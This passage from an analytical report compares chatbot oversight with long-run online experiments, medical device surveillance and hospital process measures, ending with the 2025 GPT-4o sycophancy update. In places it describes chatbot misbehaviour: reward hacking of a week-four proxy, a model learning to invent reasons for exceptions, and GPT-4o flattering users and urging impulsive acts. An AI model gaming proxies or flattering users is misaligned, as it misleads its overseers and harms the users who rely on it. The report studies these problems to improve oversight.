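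The Netflix researchers argue that two-week tests are worthwhile even though they miss some improvements. The tests would let the company run up to four times as many experiments, and about 53% more would be enough to compensate. But this argument doesn't work for harm, because running more experiments won't help people who have already used a harmful chatbot that the company mistook for a harmless one.

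The records of long experiments are also selective. Companies usually stop an experiment early if the results are terrible, so they know less about how large harms develop. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

### Reversals in content quality

Most known reversals come from a few kinds of change, including changes to pricing, aggressive attempts to raise game revenue, and changes to the quality of what people see. The table shows four reversals that involve quality or relevance.

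| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook withheld some quality rules from a random group | Activity up after 1 month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Activity down after 2 years |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after 1 year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after 3 months |
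| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In the Facebook holdout, the rules against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements mattered most. Without them, people saw more posts for a while, then gradually used Facebook less. A company that had judged these rules after a month would probably have dropped them.

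These cases offer some support for conduct review. Platforms score the quality of posts independently of how a particular viewer reacts, sometimes by paying people to rate them against written guidelines. Someone who marked down a clickbait headline on the day it appeared would have predicted the two-year result better than someone who counted clicks for a month. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that industry experts believe many quality scores improve long-term retention. A rule against flattery in chatbots might work similarly, because flattery also pleases people immediately. But Facebook needed the holdout to find out that its rules had this effect, and companies have little reason to publicise quality rules that brought no benefit.

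An early result can have the right sign but misstate the size of the long-run effect. On social media, changes to ranking can take about a month to reach half of their full effect on how many people visit each day. If the effect approaches its full size along an exponential curve, a two-week experiment would capture only about 29% of it. Effects can also shrink. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Friendly chatbots similarly lost some of their appeal within a month.

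The same change can also affect different outcomes at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes an 18-month experiment with more than seven million users of Pandora, a music-streaming service. The effect of advertising on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while its effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. A chatbot experiment may also have no single correct length, since users' reliance on the chatbot could level off long before its effect on their friendships does.

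### Learning the link from records or from experiments

Companies can use their many ordinary records to learn how early measures predict late outcomes. But people who use a product a lot this month tend to use it a lot next year for reasons unrelated to any change in the product, such as having more free time. An index based on these records will therefore usually exaggerate how much a rise in early use affects late outcomes.

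*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier Pandora experiment that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The highest level had more than twice as many advertisements as the lowest. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long experiment would have indicated.

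The researchers also compared this result with estimates from methods that don't rely on random assignment. They followed the same people over time, added detailed controls and used other sources of variation in advertising. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, which would have led Pandora to believe that more advertising made people listen more. Surveys of chatbot users usually have far fewer people and poorer records of use, so statistical adjustment is unlikely to work better there.

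A biased index can still lead to good decisions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used six months of reading and payment data to decide which subscribers to The Boston Globe should get a discount. These choices performed about as well as choices based on actual long-term revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power. A chatbot company would gain little from an index that needs six months of data, because it could measure loneliness directly by then.

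Past experiments are a better source than ordinary records. Each finished experiment provides an early effect and a late effect, and with enough of them a company can learn how the early effect predicts the late one. But chance can create a false link between the two. If a treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both look good even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

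This approach requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and usually many more. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 long experiments from DoorDash, a delivery company. They tested whether early treatment effects have the same relationship to late effects as early outcomes have to late outcomes, which surrogacy and comparability together would imply in a linear model. They found clear evidence against this (p = 0.00002). They instead predict a new experiment's late effect from the past experiments whose early effects were most similar to its own.

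Surrogacy fails in such experiments partly because the change continues after the early measurements. In a chatbot experiment, too, users of the warmer version still have five months of warm conversations ahead of them at week four, and no measure taken then can reflect their effects. A company could partly solve this by learning from earlier experiments in which the change also lasted six months, but few chatbot companies are likely to have many such experiments that measured loneliness at the end.

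### When a company aims at the proxy

An index can stop predicting long-term outcomes once a company starts using it to choose or train products. In one workshop participant's example, past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team then tries to raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but the people who open the app because of a notification aren't like those who used to open it because they found it useful.

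Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. If the older data come from informative advertisements, people in those data who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks will wrongly predict more sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would help, because people who clicked by mistake leave quickly.

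A chatbot company might find that users who mention their friends often in week four are less lonely at six months. If the company trained the chatbot to ask about friends in every conversation, users would mention them more often without necessarily seeing them. The week-four measure would then reflect the chatbot's questions rather than the users' friendships. This would be reward hacking, even if the chatbot deceived no one.

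Even without training, choosing the highest-scoring of many versions exaggerates the benefit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the true benefits of 100 versions vary by 0.02 standard deviations and the index's errors vary by 0.04. The version with the highest score will look about 0.11 better than the average version, but on average only a fifth of that lead, or 0.02, will be real. The rest is error, because a version is more likely to score highest if the index overstates its benefit. If the highest-scoring versions get their scores in a way that harms people, as in CAST, the chosen version could even be worse than average.

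A company can keep some early measures out of training and use them only as checks. It also has to update the index as its products change. Most of the experts thought an index works well only for experiments of the same type as those it was built from, so a link learned from changes to notifications might be very misleading for changes to ranking. Data on users of a reserved chatbot may be just as poor a guide to the effects of a warm one.

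### Use is not the same as well-being

The platform experiments measured whether people kept using a product and how much revenue it earned. Facebook's quality rules look good because people subject to them were more active two years later. With a companion chatbot, more activity could itself be the harm. The most loyal users may be people who have lost touch with their friends, and those the chatbot has helped to rebuild a social life may no longer need it.

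A company could therefore have an index that predicts six-month use perfectly and still choose the chatbot that makes people lonelier. Higher use doesn't always mean harm, since people may return to a chatbot because it helps them. The experiments so far haven't established a general rule for converting a change in use into a change in well-being, so the company has to measure well-being separately.

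Platforms have occasionally run experiments lasting months. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook tested a new ranking system meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction". It surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had been kept on the old system for six months, and found no difference in general well-being between the two groups. If the groups were about the same size, the survey could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations.

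This is fairly strong evidence that the average effect of that change was small. But both groups were still using Facebook, so the survey does not measure the effect of using Facebook compared with not using it. A warmer chatbot may also change people's lives more than a reordered feed does. A small average can hide a larger effect on a minority, since a 1% change overall could be a 10% change for one user in ten and no change for the rest.

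Platforms have had more success improving specific experiences than general well-being. One found that it could reduce how often strangers made unwanted contact with teenagers, but that raising general well-being was difficult. Hiding like counts in an Instagram experiment reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. A chatbot company might therefore learn more from asking users whether they had cancelled plans to keep chatting, or had asked a friend for help that week, than from asking how satisfied they were with life. It would still need to find out whether answers to the more specific questions predict loneliness.

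### Holdouts when the product keeps changing

Long experiments have a problem of their own, which is that the treatment rarely stays the same. In many holdouts, one group keeps the old product while the other gets every new feature as it arrives. Sigerson and colleagues suggest thinking of the outcome at time t as depending on the whole sequence of treatments:

Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ)

Someone who always uses ChatGPT's default model can end up using four different models in six months. Comparing other users with a holdout group kept on the oldest model would measure the combined effect of all the replacements. That would help a regulator who wanted to know whether a company's updates had left users better or worse off, but it wouldn't show which update was responsible. Algorithms that learn from user data can also change during an experiment without any new work by developers.

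A company could instead hold out a behavior, for example by letting each new model urge a small random group of users to stay and talk while preventing it from doing so with everyone else. The models would change, but the difference in how they treat the two groups would stay roughly constant. Facebook did something similar when it withheld quality rules from one group for two years. Withholding a rule would be hard to justify if the company already had good reason to think the rule protects people, so this design suits rules whose benefits are in real doubt, such as limits on warmth.

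The workshop experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. Even a few are useful, because checking an index takes far fewer experiments than building one.

Such a check needs many participants to be informative. With 6,300 people per group answering the final questionnaire, the measured effect on loneliness would have a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations. If the index had forecast an effect of 0.04, the company could probably tell if the true effect was −0.04, but not if it was 0.02. Reliably detecting a forecast error of 0.02 would take about 39,000 people per group. Few outside researchers could recruit that many, but Facebook's 2018 survey was larger.

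## Surveillance of medical devices and quality of care

Medical regulators also deal with products whose harms can take years to appear, and they use both kinds of oversight. Before a hip implant goes on sale, they check how the manufacturer designed and made it. Afterwards, they look for patients whose implants have failed. People who judge hospitals can likewise check whether doctors gave the right treatment or count how many patients survived.

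### Checks before and after sale

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires manufacturers to write down what a device must do, test the design against those requirements and control production. This process-based oversight is good at catching departures from a design that works. In 2000, for example, Sulzer recalled a hip socket after surgeons had implanted 17,000 of them. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* (Mahomed, Syed and colleagues, 2008) traces the sockets' failures to a manufacturing change that left residue on them after final cleaning. An inspector can look for such residue without waiting for an implant to fail.

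A hip implant made exactly to specification can still fail if its design is wrong. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) examined 193 recalls. The FDA attributed 56 of them to device design, the most common cause, and 22 to control of the manufacturing process.

A clinical trial might reveal a bad design, but most devices go on sale without one. A manufacturer usually has to show only that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mahomed and colleagues counted 701 hip devices that the FDA cleared this way between 1976 and 1995, and 34 that it approved by the route that requires a controlled trial. Those trials had to follow patients for only two years, although a hip implant should last more than ten.

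Regulators therefore depend heavily on what they learn after a device goes on sale. They have three main sources of outcome data.

| Source | What it contains | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse-event reports | Deaths, injuries and malfunctions that someone connects with the device | Cases nobody reports, and the number of people who use the device without trouble |
| Registries | Operations with each implant, and later operations to replace it | Harm that doesn't lead to another operation |
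| Ordered follow-up studies | The health of a group of patients over several years | Patients who drop out, and harms too rare to occur in the group |

Even when the law requires adverse-event reports, most cases go unreported. In 1993, American surgeons performed more than 26,000 revisions (operations to replace a hip implant), and the FDA received 677 reports of problems with hip implants. If the implant caused only half of the revisions, as Mahomed and colleagues conservatively assume, the agency heard about roughly one case in 20. Reporting is difficult partly because the surgeon who removes a hip implant may not know which model it is or who put it in.

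### The metal-on-metal hip

Registries solve much of this problem because they record every implant, including the ones that work. They still took years to stop the best-known failure in the field, a hip called the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR). DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made both the ball and the socket of metal, and their surfaces shed tiny particles of cobalt and chromium that could inflame the tissue around the joint. Surgeons had offered such hips to younger, active patients because they expected smooth metal surfaces to wear slowly.

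The dates in the table come mainly from *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019). The American launch date comes from *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* (Kerger, Bernal and colleagues, 2016).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2003 | DePuy introduces the ASR |
| 2005 | DePuy launches one version, the ASR XL, in the United States |
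| 2007 | Australia's joint registry reports a high revision rate |
| 2008 | The Australian registry reports a high rate again |
| 2009 | The registry for England and Wales reports a high rate for the first time, and DePuy withdraws the ASR in Australia and New Zealand |
| August 2010 | DePuy withdraws it everywhere else |

About three years passed between the first registry signal about the ASR hip implant and its worldwide withdrawal. The delay may have been longer, because *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* dates the Australian registry's preliminary findings to 2005.

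*Living with a recalled implant* reports that around 93,000 people received an ASR hip between July 2003 and August 2010. If surgeons had implanted the hips at a steady pace, between 35,000 and 47,000 of these patients would have had their operation after the 2007 signal, depending on the month it came. The true number could be higher, since the American launch came two years after the first.

Five years after surgery, 10.9% of Australian patients with the resurfacing version of the ASR hip had needed a revision, compared with 4% of patients with other resurfacing hips. Maniatopoulos and colleagues give a ten-year revision rate of 44% for the ASR, when British guidance called for less than 5%. The five- and ten-year figures may not cover the same patients or versions, but they suggest that most failures happened after the first five years.

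Poor coverage doesn't explain the delay, at least in Australia. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* describes how the registry there had operated nationally since 2002 and checked its records against health department data, so that it captured almost every hip operation. Lübbeke, Silman and colleagues (2017), in *The role of national registries in improving patient safety*, give other reasons:

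- Registries concentrated on a single outcome, revision. A patient can have pain or tissue damage for a long time before a surgeon operates, and some failed hips never get replaced.
- They did not analyse their data in real time.
- They had little information about patients. Surgeons gave these hips to younger people, who tend to wear out any implant sooner, so a high revision rate could have more than one explanation.
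- Few studies compared metal-on-metal hips with other kinds.
- No widely used guidance set out how many failures were too many.

Time was a bigger obstacle than the number of patients. By the same calculation as for the chatbot trials, about 220 patients per group would be enough to detect a difference between 10.9% and 4%, but someone would have to follow them for five years. If failures came at a steady rate, the difference after one year would be 2.2% against 0.8%, and detecting it would take about 1,200 patients per group. Following more patients can therefore give an earlier warning, which is one reason Lübbeke and colleagues want registries in different countries to pool their data. But if the damage takes years to begin, even a worldwide registry could not detect it in the first year.

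The lack of an agreed limit would be the easiest of these problems for a chatbot company to avoid. Before releasing a warmer model, it could publish how large a rise in loneliness would make it withdraw the update. Otherwise, it will have to argue about how large a rise is too large when it already has millions of satisfied users and a reason to keep them.

### Follow-up studies that nobody finishes

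When the FDA approves a high-risk device, it can order the manufacturer to keep studying patients. This lets people use a device with slow effects before all the evidence is in, but the evidence often doesn't arrive. *Conflicting interpretations and FDA reputation* (Maor and Shoenfeld, 2024) reports that, as of 2021, manufacturers had completed 47% of the 792 device studies ordered since 1991. Another 31% were unfinished but making adequate progress, and some of these had presumably been ordered recently. The remaining 22%, or about 170 studies, were neither complete nor making adequate progress.

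Patient follow-up has been difficult even for breast implants, which are among the most closely scrutinised medical devices. Silicone implants left the American market in 1992 over safety concerns. In 2006, the FDA let two companies, Allergan and Mentor, sell them again on condition that they followed patients after surgery. By 2011, the companies had admitted losing contact with many of the women. Maor and Shoenfeld list 11 follow-up studies of breast implants. In October 2024, four were still going, four had ended early, two had been redesigned or replaced, and one was late.

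The other sources also had gaps. In 2019, the FDA disclosed that it had received more than 300,000 adverse-event reports about breast implants, over 20 times as many as the public had known about. Manufacturers had filed most of the reports in summaries that the agency didn't publish. A national registry now collects cases of a rare lymphoma linked to textured implants, but surgeons don't have to take part, and the registry leaves out cases that other doctors detect.

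Maor and Shoenfeld think the FDA has little incentive to fix this. The agency depends partly on fees from industry, which wants quick approvals, and they argue that confusion about the risks helps the agency keep several audiences content. They infer this motive from the agency's behavior, without direct evidence. A simpler explanation is that a manufacturer gains nothing from finishing a study that can only hurt its sales, and the FDA rarely penalizes it for stopping.

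The same would probably happen if a regulator allowed a new companion chatbot on condition that its maker followed users for two years. The company would lose touch with many users, and it would replace the model before anyone noticed. A permit that expired unless the company delivered the results would give it a better reason to finish the follow-up.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Some medical devices contain AI, most of them for reading scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public records of all 903 such devices that the FDA had listed by 31 August 2024. About 97% had gone through the equivalence route. Manufacturers reported a clinical study for 505 of the devices, but only 12 of those studies were randomised, and the records don't give the design for about half of the studies.

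By the same date, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses these recalls in more detail.

| Clinical study before approval | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Manufacturers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. Studies may catch faults before sale, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also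 consistent with no difference. The researchers count this as an increased risk because their model gave an increase a probability of at least 80%, a looser standard than usual.

The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalls took more than 1,092 days. These figures are probably too low, because the number of AI devices has grown quickly. Many of the 903 devices had been on sale for only a year or two, so any slow recalls among them had not happened yet.

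The pace of device recalls would be far too slow for chatbots. Three quarters of the recalls took longer than 263 days, and OpenAI has been replacing its models within six months. A regulator that slow would usually reach a decision about a model that no longer had any users.

Reports from users gave little warning of the recalls. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Manufacturers may have learned of these faults in another way, perhaps through their own tests, or the reports may have been impossible to match to the device.

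Where the researchers found reports, the most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 of the 43. A manufacturer can test a device thoroughly for its intended use without learning how it performs in other uses. Testing of general-purpose chatbots has the same weakness on a larger scale, since people use them for company or therapy whether or not the developer intended it.

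A low recall rate isn't good evidence that devices help patients. A program that reads scans no better than the radiologists already doing so might never be recalled. Windecker and colleagues doubt that procedural rules can ensure good results for patients without rules about outcomes, and they point out that procedures soon go out of date in a field that moves this fast.

### What AI law has borrowed

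The metal-on-metal failures helped prompt the European Union to rewrite its device law in 2017, with stronger duties to monitor products after sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must have a quality management system and technical documentation, which are process controls. After sale, they must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died.

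These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

An ordinary companion chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of these duties wouldn't cover it. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could be high-risk because it is a medical device. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately track and report serious incidents. They can report an incident only if there is an identifiable victim and someone suspects that the AI was involved. A suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot could qualify, but a small rise in lost friendships probably wouldn't, because nobody could tell which losses the chatbot had caused.

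Under American law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what it is for. A chatbot marketed to treat depression is a device, while one marketed for company or general wellbeing usually isn't, even if its users are depressed. The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to discuss generative AI devices for mental health on 6 November 2025, including what evidence to require before sale and what to monitor afterwards. It had not authorised any such devices by then. The chatbots people confided in were therefore outside the system of reports and ordered studies, and lawmakers have regulated them mainly through rules on conduct.

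The FDA has also adapted its process controls to software that changes. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make to an AI device and how it will test each one. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A chatbot developer could do the same with a fixed set of test conversations that every new model has to pass. Tests for a device that reads scans can use scans with a known diagnosis, but the chatbot tests would be useful only to the extent that passing them protects users.

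### Structure, process and outcome in hospitals

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) distinguishes three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting, such as equipment and the qualifications of staff. Process is what doctors do, for example whether they take a proper history and choose a suitable treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery or death. For a companion chatbot, structure might include whether the company employs psychologists, process is how the chatbot behaves, and outcome is how its users' lives go.

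Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of medical care, but gave several reasons for using them carefully. Many things other than care affect them. Some take decades to appear, so the results "are not available when they are needed". People also can't tell from a bad outcome which part of the care was at fault. Judgments of process are less final, but they may be more relevant to whether doctors are practising medicine properly.

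A sound medical rule can harm some patients, as one of Donabedian's examples shows. Doctors considered it good practice to fix a dislocated hip in a certain position, but this could be crippling for Navajo patients, who often sat on the floor or in the saddle. A reviewer using a checklist would have approved the operation. Similarly, advice to call an old friend may help most lonely people but harm someone whose friends all drink.

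Donabedian also warned that reviewers often judge the record of care rather than the care itself. In one hospital, the pathologist had reported an abnormality of the womb in 60% to 65% of samples, but experts who re-examined the samples put the true rate at 5% to 8%. Anyone who relied on the pathologist's reports would have thought the surgery well justified. Reviewers of chatbots have an advantage because a transcript is a complete record of what the chatbot wrote, although as a record of the user's life it is no better than a doctor's notes.

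### Twenty-seven patients or 1,350

The strongest argument for process measures in hospitals is a calculation in *Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) of how much data it would take to discover that one hospital treated heart attacks worse than another. Large randomised trials had shown that four kinds of drug saved lives: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. From the trial results, Mant and Hicks estimated that giving these drugs to every suitable patient would cut mortality from 30% to about 14%.

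They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients and 450 heart attack admissions a year. Hospital A uses none of the treatments, and 30% of its patients die. Hospital B uses them for some patients, so fewer die. The table gives the approximate number of patients each hospital would need to supply for an assessor to have 80% power to detect the difference.

| Deaths at hospital B | Comparing deaths | Comparing treatment |
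| --- | --- | --- |
| 21% | 450 (one year) | 12 (under two weeks) |
| 25% | 1,350 (three years) | 27 (about three weeks) |
| 29% | 33,000 (73 years) | 150 (four months) |

In the middle row, B must be using the treatments about 31% as much as it could to have a death rate of 25%. The hospitals differ by 31 percentage points in treatment but only 5 points in deaths, so the difference in treatment is far easier to detect. In the last row, B saves one extra life for every hundred patients, a worthwhile improvement, but detecting it by counting deaths would take longer than a working lifetime.

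The comparison somewhat favours process measures, because a hospital that uses none of the treatments is easy to recognise. But if hospital A used them 40% as much as it could and B 71%, about 40 patients per hospital would still be enough to tell them apart. Mant and Hicks also favoured death rates by assuming that the drugs' benefits add up fully and that the hospitals have identical patients. If the death rate without treatment were 11%, which is more typical, all four drugs together would lower it by only 5 percentage points.

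They consider it a more serious weakness that their analysis includes only care that trials have already tested. If the skill of the cardiac arrest team matters a great deal, for example, death rates would reflect it but an audit of prescriptions wouldn't.

Reviewing a chatbot's conduct likewise requires far fewer observations than measuring its effects on users. If an old chatbot urges users to stay in 1% of conversations and a new one does so in 20%, reviewers need fewer than 50 conversations with each to detect the change. A trial would need thousands of people to detect a small effect on loneliness.

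Cancer doctors use process measures because outcomes can take years to measure. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* (Higashi, 2010) describes a Japanese project that wrote 206 such measures, including whether patients with stage 3 bowel cancer received standard chemotherapy within eight weeks of surgery. The usual outcome measure, five-year survival, takes five years to calculate, and by then it is less useful for improving care. *Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about cancer recurrence.

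### Good scores without better outcomes

If process measures are efficient substitutes for outcomes, hospitals that score well on them should have healthier patients. Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues (2021) checked this in *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, using eight years of public data from nearly all Dutch hospitals. They compared measures such as timely treatment and preventive antibiotics with deaths, infections, complications and incomplete removal of tumours.

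Of 204 comparisons within single years, 27 were statistically significant. In 16 of these, hospitals with better process or structure scores had better outcomes, and in the other 11 they had worse outcomes. Chance alone would produce about 10 significant results. Measures with the strongest scientific support did no better. When the researchers averaged each hospital's results over several years, 8 of 38 links were significant in the expected direction and 2 in the opposite direction. This is more encouraging, but most of the links were still not detected. Outcomes also did not reliably improve at hospitals whose process scores rose.

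Older research is mixed. One American study of heart disease and pneumonia found significant links between process scores and deaths in 31 of 39 comparisons, though the scores predicted only small differences in deaths. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a review of 36 studies, reports conflicting results even among studies that used the same method. Of those that examined case notes, one found fewer deaths at hospitals that followed good practice more closely, but another did not.

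These findings are consistent with aspirin and antibiotics being effective. Salampessy and colleagues offer several explanations for why the benefit of a treatment that helps each patient might not show up in a comparison of hospitals. A hospital with many infections may become stricter about antibiotics, so that poor outcomes lead to good process scores. Hospitals may also inflate their scores when money or reputation depends on them. Finally, patients differ between hospitals in ways that statistical adjustment doesn't fully account for.

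Another possible reason, based on Mant and Hicks's argument, is that death rates are too noisy to show the effect of treatment clearly. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals' use of the four heart drugs varies by 5 percentage points around an average of 50%, which changes their death rates by about 0.8 points. With 450 patients a year, chance would add variation of about 2 points, and differences between patients might add 3. The correlation between treatment and deaths would then be only about 0.22, and a study of 78 hospitals would miss it roughly half the time, even though the drugs save lives.

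Averaging data over several years removes only the unreliability due to chance. In the example, five years of data would raise the correlation only to 0.25, because the differences between patients would remain. So the fact that averaging made little difference to Salampessy and colleagues' results doesn't rule out unreliable data as an explanation, as they think it does.

Whichever explanation is right, the Dutch results limit the uses of process scores. A hospital manager who finds that patients aren't getting their antibiotics should fix the problem, because trials support the treatment, but a patient who chooses a hospital by its antibiotic score may gain nothing. Similarly, reviewers could be right to stop a chatbot from flattering people even if parents could learn very little from a ranking of chatbots by conduct.

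### Exceptions and averages

The Japanese project also had to deal with patients for whom the rule is wrong. For example, heart attack patients should get aspirin unless they are allergic to it. Assessors can leave such patients out, but then doctors get no credit for noticing the allergy. Assessors can also count a documented reason as a pass, as most of the Japanese measures do, or set the target at 95% instead of 100%. The 95% target leaves doctors no reason to invent exceptions afterwards.

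A standard for chatbots would need more exceptions than one for cancer care, because the right reply depends more on the user's situation. Reviewers could accept an exception when the conversation contains a good reason for it, but a chatbot in training might then learn to supply reasons for exceptions.

The way assessors add up scores can also hide bad care. Kara and colleagues found 145 studies that combined several process measures into one. Most counted the share of all required steps that patients received. About a third used all-or-none scoring, in which a patient counts as a success only if every step was right. Only a quarter of the studies gave a reason for their choice of method. Suppose reviewers check 100 chatbot conversations on 20 points each and find one fault in each of 20 conversations. The chatbot scores 99% by the share of points met and 80% by all-or-none scoring. If a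 single bad reply can do serious harm, the all-or-none score is more informative.

### What made process measures trustworthy

Mant and Hicks could use aspirin as a measure of quality because other people's trials had already shown that it improves outcomes. They say that monitoring a process is inappropriate without evidence that it leads to better outcomes. Before the CAST trial, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which was plausible but lacked that evidence. A review of their prescriptions would have rated this care highly even though it killed people.

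Medicine doesn't always meet this condition. Higashi notes that a liver scan before bowel cancer surgery is standard care because the result affects treatment, but no randomised trial has tested whether patients who get the scan do better. The Japanese project relied on expert panels in such cases. It also included care that nobody expects to prolong life, such as explaining the risks of a treatment, because respect for patients is worth having for its own sake. The same reasoning supports some rules for chatbots, such as not lying to users about being human, even if a trial found that the lie made them less lonely.

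For rules that do depend on effects, the evidence is much weaker than it was for aspirin, where Mant and Hicks relied on combined results from many trials with deaths as the outcome. Even the rule against flattery, which perhaps has the best support, depends on an exploratory result from one three-week trial.

Expert consensus would be a weaker basis for rules about chatbots than for rules about cancer care, because oncologists have treated and followed patients for decades and nobody has observed chatbot users for that long. Medicine's experience therefore supports testing individual chatbot behaviors in large trials before reviewers rely on rules about them.

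### Where the comparison breaks down

An artificial hip doesn't change after surgery, so a failure ten years later is evidence about a known device. But manufacturers do change the devices they sell. Dubin and colleagues followed 373 high-risk devices and found that the FDA approved a median of 2.5 modifications to each per year. Most concerned manufacturing, and only 1.2% were of the type that requires clinical data. Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the recalls, since a heavily used device may have more of both. But the FDA approved two models of heart defibrillator lead as modifications of older devices, and hundreds of thousands of patients received these leads before the makers recalled them.

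A registry still works when a device is modified, as long as it records which version each patient received. A chatbot registry would have to record every model a user talked to and what each model did in their conversations, because the same model behaves differently with different people. Companies already hold this information, but linking it to data on users' health and friendships would raise privacy problems. A hip registry largely avoids these problems because it only has to record whether a patient had another operation.

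Hip failures are also easy to count. Each revision has a known date and surgeon, and few people need one soon after getting a good implant, so about 220 patients per group could reveal the ASR's high failure rate at five years. Losing touch with a friend has no agreed date, and it happens to many people who have never used a chatbot. Detecting the small rise in lost friendships in the earlier example would take 58,000 people per group.

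Chatbots are in one respect easier to oversee than implants, because they are easier to change. When DePuy withdrew the ASR hip implant, tens of thousands of people still had one inside them, and many later needed another operation. A company can change how its chatbot behaves for every user in a day, and change it back if the evidence turns out to be wrong. It can therefore act on weaker evidence than a surgeon would need before removing a hip implant.

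## Reviewing the conduct of deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT behaved for all users and reversed the change within a week. Before the release, the company had to choose between good ratings from users and the doubts of some of its own testers.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of recent data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

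OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions from talking to the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
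| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. The expert testers didn't name it as a problem either, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave its good quantitative results more weight than this vague unease and launched the model.

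The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then changed its launch process by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a release over behavior problems, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it is still only a proxy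 for benefit to users. Many men from the Cambridge-Somerville programme were satisfied with it thirty years later, although it had probably harmed them.

The episode is good evidence that people who examine a model's conduct can notice a problem that ratings miss. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI surer that users liked the model. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, since it was obvious within two days of release.

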